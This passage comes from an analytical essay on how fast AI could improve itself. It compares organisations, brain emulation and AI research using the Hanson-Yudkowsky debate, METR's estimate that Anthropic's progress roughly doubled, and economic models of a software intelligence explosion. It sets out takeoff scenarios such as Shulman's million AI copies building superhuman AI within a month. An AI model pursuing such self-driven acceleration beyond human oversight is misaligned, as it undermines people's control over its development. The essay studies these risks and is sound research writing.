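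Engelbart's failure fits both explanations, because other companies copied the mouse and it didn't make anyone cleverer. So the case is good evidence that an organisation of unimproved people won't take off just because its tools help make better tools, but weak evidence about a system that can improve its own thinking. US economic growth also supports the first point. Computers of the kind Engelbart imagined spread to nearly every office, yet output per person grew by about 2% a year in the 50 years after his demonstration, no faster than before.

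### Why organisations improve slowly

People need months or years to agree on a new way of working and learn it. Yudkowsky adds that improvements to how people make improvements are also delayed because their payoffs are uncertain and they tend to be public goods, which benefit even people who didn't help pay for them. He gives the example of prediction markets, in which people pool what they know by betting on future events. He thought that he or Hanson could take five minutes and name five promising improvements of this kind that society was failing to fund.

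Some of these delays would shrink if software took over more of the organisation's work. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion argued that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. That seems right, and the same applies to an implant whose electronics do most of the thinking. AI already does a growing share of the work in some research organisations, and as that share rises, their pace depends less on people.

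Hanson's picture of many parties trading improvements mainly bears on whether one group gets far ahead of the rest. It doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because a whole economy could improve quickly with nobody in the lead. Yudkowsky joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson agreed, and said anyone who expected a particular one to be fast should explain why it would be the exception. Both thought brain emulation might be an exception, at least compared with the economy we know.

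### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

To build a brain emulation, researchers record how living neurons behave, map the connections between them, and combine the results in a computer model. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would remember the event, or know that it didn't, because it works by the same internal causes as the writer's brain.

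Mapping a brain destroys it. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. To map the whole brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. Human neurons are larger and more complicated than a fish's, so mapping each one with today's methods would cost more than $100.

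The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked only 104 of them. Uncompressed images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

Work on fruit flies is much further along. On 3 September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced the first complete connectome, or wiring map, of a male fly's brain and its equivalent of a spinal cord (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). The map covers 166,700 neurons and lets researchers trace signals from the eyes to the nerves that move the body. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026) that the map took ten years to make, including 44 person-years of checking by hand. Within two days of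 the release, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, had used the map and the AI model GPT-6 Astra to make a simulated fly that flew in the video game Minecraft.

The contrast between ten years and two days is a good guide to where the delays are, although the flying fly was a much smaller achievement than the map. The checking took about half an hour of human work per neuron. At that rate, checking a human brain would take about 23 million person-years, and nobody plans to do it that way. Zanichelli and colleagues say the latest AI methods have cut key error rates at least tenfold, but checking a human brain would need a far larger saving.

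None of the simulated flies is an emulation yet. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons that made a simulated body walk and groom itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model can't form memories, because nothing in it changes the strength of its connections. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, finds that most of the demonstrations that followed the September map didn't really run from the fly's senses to its movements. The maker of one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, admitted that it worked on only one song and hardly used what the fly saw.

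A wiring map shows how many synapses connect one neuron to another, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how easily each neuron fires. Mineault describes a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues that worked without this information by giving every neuron the same properties. It set the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of synapses by a single number, which the team found by trial and error. The model still reproduced some simple fly behaviour, but Mineault warns that wiring explains less of a mammal's behaviour than of a fly's, because mammals learn much more of theirs.

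So for a person, the missing details could be the most important ones. An emulated scientist who couldn't form memories would be useless for research. Nobody knows which details an emulation needs, and even the best recordings in mice cover only about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend first working out how structure determines behaviour in worms, fish and flies, then applying the rules to larger brains. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so more money and staff could speed it up considerably.

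### Once the first emulation runs

The first emulation would have only human abilities, but its owners could copy and edit it like any other software. If the emulation ran at 1,000 times normal speed in a simulated office, its owners could see in less than four days how an edit affected ten years of its life.

Brain emulation would probably start out slow and expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If a human neuron needed the same, the whole brain would take at least 1.3 million gigabytes, which is the memory of about 4,500 of the leading AI chips of 2025. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost more than $13,000 an hour. That cost would have to fall more than a hundredfold before an emulation could compete with a well-paid scientist. In the 2008 debate, the economist James Miller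 also expected the first emulation to be disappointing, perhaps taking ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

Hanson expects the cost of brain emulation to fall a lot. In his account, once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade. When one succeeds, its closest rivals are probably no more than about a year behind. The successful group then looks for shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation stays sane, and finds several large savings before further ones get harder to find. Sales begin when an emulation costs less than the wages of the people it can replace, though regulators and customers may take months or years to accept it.

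After that, the economy would grow faster. Today a country can build factories faster than it can raise and train people to work in them. Emulated workers could be manufactured already trained, so the workforce could grow as fast as industry could make computers. Hanson expects growth to settle at a much faster rate, as it did after farming and industry began.

He bases the new rate on those earlier jumps. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15 years, which is 60 times as fast. The change from hunting to farming sped up growth about 250 times. A similar jump from today's rate would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

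Two past jumps are not much to extrapolate from. The workforce argument is stronger because it gives a reason for growth to speed up, but it doesn't establish a rate. However fast its workers think, an economy can't double every month unless its mines, power stations and chip factories do too.

### Shulman's case for a faster takeoff

Carl Shulman, who took part in the debate as a guest, thinks that emulations could take off before the rest of the economy had time to adjust. His argument uses three quantities. The first, s, is the research done so far on improving emulations, counted in researcher-years. The second, h, is the amount of computing hardware that the project has. The third, e, is how many emulated researchers it can run on each unit of hardware. The research then grows at the rate

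ds/dt = h × e

and e rises as s does, because research makes emulations cheaper to run.

Suppose 1,000 people worked for ten years to build the first affordable emulation, a total of 10,000 researcher-years. If the project then gets enough hardware to run a million emulated researchers, they can double that total in under four days. If the emulations become twice as efficient each time total research doubles, each further doubling also takes under four days. If they become only 40% more efficient each time, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the first ten would still take less than ten months altogether and make the emulations about 29 times as efficient.

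This is the same kind of loop as AI research on AI software, with the same uncertainty about returns to research. It also has the same problem of duplicated work, which Shulman's equation leaves out. If a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast (the square root of a thousand), the first doubling takes about four months instead of four days. The project also has to get the hardware. Even after a hundredfold cut in the computing power required, a million emulations would need about 45 million of the chips described above. Shulman expects a government to hand over a large share of its country's server farms.

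Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic mistake. He argued that a group that could make cheap emulations would become rich, but wealth wouldn't make it better at inventing cheaper ones, and rivals with money could invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leading group could use its own emulations as researchers and would get them at cost. Hanson replied that these weren't really cheap, because the group gave up the rent it could have charged for each one. He added that if firms gained much from buying from themselves, large conglomerates would do better than they do.

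Hanson's point holds if the group can rent out its emulations freely, but the group in Shulman's model has a reason not to, since anyone who obtained a copy could steal the design. While the group kept its secret, rivals would have to pay human researchers far more for the same work, however much they could borrow. The dispute depends largely on how long the secret lasts. Hanson thinks leaks would be common, while Shulman says that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, which could be long enough in his model.

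Yudkowsky had a different doubt. He saw emulations as people made of silicon instead of carbon, and Hanson's economy as "just more of the same but faster". He asked how anyone could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad if nobody understands how it thinks. Anyone who could do that could probably also make it more intelligent. This is a good objection to the large savings Hanson expects, but a weaker one to the claim about speed, because copies of an ordinary scientist could still do research much faster than any human team.

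Those copies might work on AI instead of emulations, which would turn the emulation route into the machine route. Shulman imagined an AI researcher who did a hundred years of study in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person. In a month they would do about 83 million years of work, which he thought would be enough to build a superhuman AI from scratch.

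### What decides the speed

A mind's material doesn't determine how fast it can improve. Miller's first emulation would be wholly electronic but think more slowly than the person it came from. If biologists could somehow duplicate a trained scientist overnight, with all her knowledge, the biological route would lose its slowest step.

Copying and testing explain the differences better. For implants, organisations and the first emulation, one of these steps has to wait for people, but for later emulations neither would.

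The law could still slow the improvement of emulations. Yudkowsky objected that cutting corners on an emulation until it stopped being sane would amount to torture and murder, and Hanson answered that some emulations might volunteer. If governments gave emulations the same protection as human patients and had human officials review every change, emulations would improve about as quickly as brain implants do, even if they ran on the fastest chips in the world.

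## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies already give much of their work on AI to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. We can therefore measure this improvement loop, while the loops for embryo selection and emulation are still hypothetical. Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the systems being measured. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who accuses the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". One outside group has examined Anthropic's internal data, and that group's estimate deserves more weight than the companies' own.

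### One round of AI research

The table divides a round of AI research into six stages and shows who does what in each, based mainly on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Stage | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Suggests experiments and next steps | Choose the problems and abandon dead ends |
| Code | Writes most of it and looks for bugs | Set goals and review changes |
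| Experiments | Runs them and tries variations | Decide which to pursue and which results to trust |
| Training | Finds and fixes faults | Decide what to train and how large to make it |
| Evaluation | Runs tests and grades many answers | Judge what the scores mean |
| Release | Helps to test and secure the model | Decide whether to release it |

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer there added eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and not their value. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

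AI is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a speed-up of real training.

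In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of AI agents study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak model alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

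Choosing what to do next is harder for AI models. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choices. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

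By September 2026, OpenAI had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. This would quadruple total research only if a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a day of a person's. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

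AI can shorten the delays around training more easily than the training itself. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that usually takes two to three days. But a three-month training run still takes three months when an AI wrote the code.

Evaluation may become harder as models improve. METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR had too few longer tasks to test it on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the skills that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. At the end of the round, OpenAI has chosen to have people rather than AI decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

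### How long a round takes

No company publishes its generation time, so outsiders have to estimate it from model release dates. The table lists some of Anthropic's leading models and leaves out minor upgrades.

| Model | Made public | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.5 months |
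| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 2 months |

The average gap between model releases is a little over three months, and the gaps became shorter over time. These gaps depend heavily on which models we count. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5, but only two months after GPT-5.6.

These gaps between releases can make a round look shorter than it is. If a company trains several models at once, each can take a year to develop even though a new one appears every two months. Some releases are also quick refinements of an existing model, and readers can't tell which from the names.

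The gain per release also varies widely. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates that the model scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

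Release dates can also make a round look longer than it is, because a company can use a model for research before outsiders have access. Anthropic's staff, for example, worked with Mythos Preview before its announcement. The length of a round depends on when a model starts helping with research, and the public may not learn that date until months later, if at all.

A full round therefore probably takes between three months and a year, and six months is a reasonable guess. That is about a fiftieth of the 26 to 31 years estimated earlier for a round of iterated embryo selection. Even if an AI round took a year, it would still be far shorter than a round of embryo selection.

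### How fast the algorithms improve

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put models that had taken different tests on a common scale and compared the computing power used to train each one. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, it doubles about every four and a half months, and training becomes about 2.4 times as efficient in six months.

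Other estimates are quite different. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of them:

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold |
| Pretraining, from an earlier study by Ho and colleagues | 3-fold |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold |
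| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold |

The estimates for all stages include the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools, where much of the recent progress has happened. The term "algorithms" usually covers better training data as well.

Researchers normally estimate algorithmic progress as the part of a model's improvement that extra computing power can't explain. Suppose a new model improves on its predecessor by as much as 30 times the computing power would have achieved without new ideas. If outsiders believe the developer used five times as much computing power, they attribute the remaining factor of six to algorithms. If the developer actually used only twice as much, the correct factor is 15.

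In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in Claude's abilities to algorithms. He says outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power went into training the company's models. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year across the industry. Combined with sixfold annual growth in efficiency, this would make algorithms responsible for only slightly more than half of progress, so Kaplan's account implies a larger role for them at Anthropic.

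Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if a company's final model takes little computing power to train, the company can still use a vast number of chips to work out how to train it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

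None of these rates measures how much AI contributes to AI research. Algorithms were already improving quickly when people did nearly all the work. If AI is now speeding up the research, the rate of improvement should have risen by more than extra staff and chips alone would have raised it.

### More code, but how much more software?

The increase in AI-written code is a poor measure of progress, because the amount of useful software has almost certainly not grown as fast. GitHub, the website where most programmers store their work, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025, and Anthropic says GitHub was on course for about 14 billion in 2026.

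Two studies of ordinary programmers help show how much of the extra activity leads to results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that the code was worth twice as much, because people with a target may split their work into smaller pieces or take on less important tasks.

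Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads also lagged behind coding activity.

Amdahl's law, the formula used earlier for brain implants, gives one explanation. A 180% increase means coding is 2.8 times as fast. If coding is 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else changes, the whole job goes 1.3 times as fast, which matches the result. The rest of the work might include deciding what users want, testing the product and getting colleagues to agree.

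If AI research had the same mix of work, coding eight times as fast would make the research only about 1.5 times as fast, and instant coding would make it only 1.6 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, is more optimistic, assuming that the new code in Anthropic's eightfold rise is as good as the old. Under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

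AI research will probably gain more from AI than ordinary software development will. An AI company that finds a faster way to train models can use it the same day, while a new app has to compete for users. Many research results can also be measured with a clear score, such as how long a training program takes to run. Agents can therefore test a change, keep it if it helps and try another, which speeds up the experiments as well as the coding.

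But AI research has its own delays. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Experiments also need chips, however quickly an agent writes their code. So the 30% rise in software releases doesn't measure how much AI research has sped up, but it is a good reason not to infer the speedup from the amount of code.

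### Whether AI progress has sped up

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

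The main published measurement is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's older models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the older models were underrated, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration would be measurement error.

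The estimated speedup also depends on the chosen starting date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's estimates from the spring of 2026, in which the index rises 1.86 times as fast as before if the new trend starts with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. The higher estimate is almost entirely due to Mythos Preview, and one unusually good model can be mistaken for a lasting change of pace.

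Unreleased models that came after Mythos Preview continued the faster trend, which makes that explanation less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress.

Faster AI progress could have causes other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by about 90% in April 2024, when AI agents did very little research. Companies began to concentrate on reasoning models around that time. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of that acceleration, but a new training method could in principle have caused the doubling too.

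*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI, though they thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about twice its old pace with AI and about 1.2 times its old pace without it, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

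Outsiders can't check the 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. But METR took no payment for the work, and it disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing. Its estimate is close to Anthropic's own. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document.

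The estimate applies to tasks with clear answers. It doesn't show that Claude is getting better twice as fast at managing a company or choosing a research topic.

### How much faster the researchers work

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose half of progress used to come from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their work and the experiments matter equally, researchers have to become nine times as fast to triple the rate at which they find better algorithms.

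The speed-up required depends on how much of progress comes from algorithms. Kaplan's account makes it plausible that they used to supply four-fifths of it. If so, algorithms would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast, which would require researchers to work about five times as fast. Cotra also allows for easy ideas running out sooner and estimates a speed-up of about ten times, with a great deal of uncertainty.

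Anthropic said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reads as a speed-up of about 40 times. In its response to Anthropic's claims, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a speed-up of about five times would be enough.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By November, Cotra writes, staff were informally reporting about twelve times as much. If the twelvefold estimate and METR's doubling are both roughly right, Anthropic's earlier figure of 40 was much too high.

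However, people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic itself thinks the true figure in March was somewhat below four. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence because it was small, its questions were too coarse and their framing could have influenced the answers. Programmers may also count work that wasn't worth doing before AI made it easy. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them without AI, so Anthropic didn't save that time.

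### How nearly closed the loop is

In AI research, AI now does much of the work between a question and its answer, while people still choose most of the questions, judge the answers and decide how to use the chips. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

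OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend in time horizons and tentatively expect that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. People could still choose the research topics in either case.

An acceleration can also be large without being self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster even with no more people or chips. They calculate that this requires each extra ECI point to make research at least 15% more productive. The calculation uses an estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth 0.065 of a point, so a full point takes a gain of about 15%. It also assumes that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. The threshold would be lower if effort yielded more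 than that and higher if it yielded less.

They think the loop has been below this threshold so far. In February 2025, Claude gave engineers little or no measurable help, and by Opus 4.8 it had gained 16 points. Even if it now made research four times as productive, productivity would have grown by only about 9% per point, compounded.

The more recent reports from Anthropic's staff don't change this conclusion. If the speed-up rose from fourfold to twelvefold in about seven months, and the index rose at its recent rate of about 29 points a year, research became roughly 7% more productive with each point. This relies on the staff's own estimates, and it treats any speed-up in people's work as a speed-up of all research, which probably makes the result too high.

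The share of code that AI writes can't show when the self-improvement loop crosses the threshold, because it is already above 80% and can't rise much further. A better test would be to give similar research teams the same number of chips and randomly assign each team either the newest model or the previous one. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, a team using Opus 4.8 would need to make at least 15% more research progress than a team using Opus 4.7.

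## What could slow the machine loop

A round of AI research takes perhaps six months, but the argument also depends on those rounds continuing to produce gains well past human level. Good ideas could run out, or AI researchers could spend most of their time waiting for chips, data or training runs. To slow AI to the pace of embryo selection, these obstacles would have to stretch each round from months to decades or make the gains from each round very small.

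### A model of AI research

Recent studies of AI progress start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. One simple measure of A is how much training it takes to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut this amount about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

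As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate by about a quarter.

Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on computing power, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it:

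L = C × A

Putting this into the first formula and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If the number of chips is fixed, growth speeds up as A rises only when λ/β, the returns to research, is greater than 1. When research effort grows steadily, this ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

The growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β does, but the same ratio can give different exponents. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, the ratio is also 1.5 but the exponent is only 1.1, so growth accelerates more gradually.

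The table follows two loops with the same chips throughout. In both, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | Returns above 1 | Returns below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Returns to research, λ/β | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Growth exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10 years |

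Returns below 1 would rule out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates without extra chips, but AI could still improve much faster than people. The loop on the right never accelerates, yet it makes software about a thousand times as efficient in ten years, by which time a child conceived at the start would be nine.

### Estimates of the returns

No field of research in history has sped up without more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), who find that past progress in software and AI algorithms would have slowed in percentage terms with a constant workforce. The same is true of industries from farming to semiconductors. These findings imply that β is above zero, but they don't show whether λ/β is above 1, because no earlier technology could add to its own research staff by becoming more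 efficient.

The earlier estimate of 1.2 is slightly above the threshold of 1, but its range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both fast acceleration and a rapid slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the returns to research equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They assume that efficiency has tripled each year and that staff and research chips have also roughly tripled, which gives an estimate of 1.

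The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grew. The same method gives about 0.4 if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate in the previous section, and 2.1 if it grew tenfold, the highest. But the tenfold estimate is recent, and research effort may have grown faster recently too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort also grew tenfold a year, the result is 1 again.

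These calculations count chips as part of research effort, whereas better software adds only AI labour. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill try to separate chips from labour in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their figures imply that in a typical year software efficiency grew about threefold, research computing power 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output, the returns to computing power and labour combined are just under 1, and the returns to labour alone are about 0.3.

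That would rule out a software-only explosion, but the two-thirds figure is an assumption about how chips and labour combine. They may combine quite differently when labour is a thousand times more plentiful.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this need for computing power one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion. Past a certain point, adding AI researchers might not speed up progress because there wouldn't be enough chips to run their experiments.

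How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion can happen only if labour and computing power are good substitutes and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

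A common formula for combining the two inputs is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is research output, E is computing power for experiments, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows how much output rises when labour grows and E stays the same.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
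| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 | 1.98 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour can double the output. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the real elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of staff and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If small models are good enough for testing ideas, more efficient software lets a company run more tests on the same chips. A company can't escape the limit this way if tests are informative only near full size.

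The ceiling of 2 also depends on the starting assumption that labour and chips matter equally today. For a company with all of today's chips but only one employee, the same formula would imply that hiring a thousand more people could never double output. That is absurd, because one person couldn't keep the chips busy with useful work. If labour is the scarcer input now and has a weight of 90%, the ceiling rises to 10.

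Spending data suggest a lower ceiling. A company that spends efficiently spends more on the inputs that matter more, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of a third for labour, the ceiling is 1.5. But the estimate dates from 2024 and covers the cost of particular models, so it is a rough guide to research as a whole.

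Some new methods also work much better in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues say that research by Gundlach and others shows this conclusively for past progress. If companies stopped adding chips, they would get less from each new idea. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training computing power stayed constant, which would halve the estimated returns to research from 1.2 to 0.6. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block a software-only explosion. However, researchers may have found so many methods for large models because they expected to build them. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without extra computing power.

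Computing power is the most serious obstacle to acceleration, but it wouldn't slow AI to a human pace as long as companies keep adding chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Even if experiments alone set the pace of research, efficiency would also double every seven months with returns of 1.

### Training runs

A leading model takes about three months to train, and most discoveries about better training are useless until someone trains a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how much retraining would delay an intelligence explosion once AI has taken over all AI research.

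The analysis, by Tom Davidson, starts with the number of times software must double in efficiency before progress becomes twice as fast. In the model above, this number is 1/(λ − β), which is five for the accelerating loop in the table. Davidson's central estimate is also about five, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

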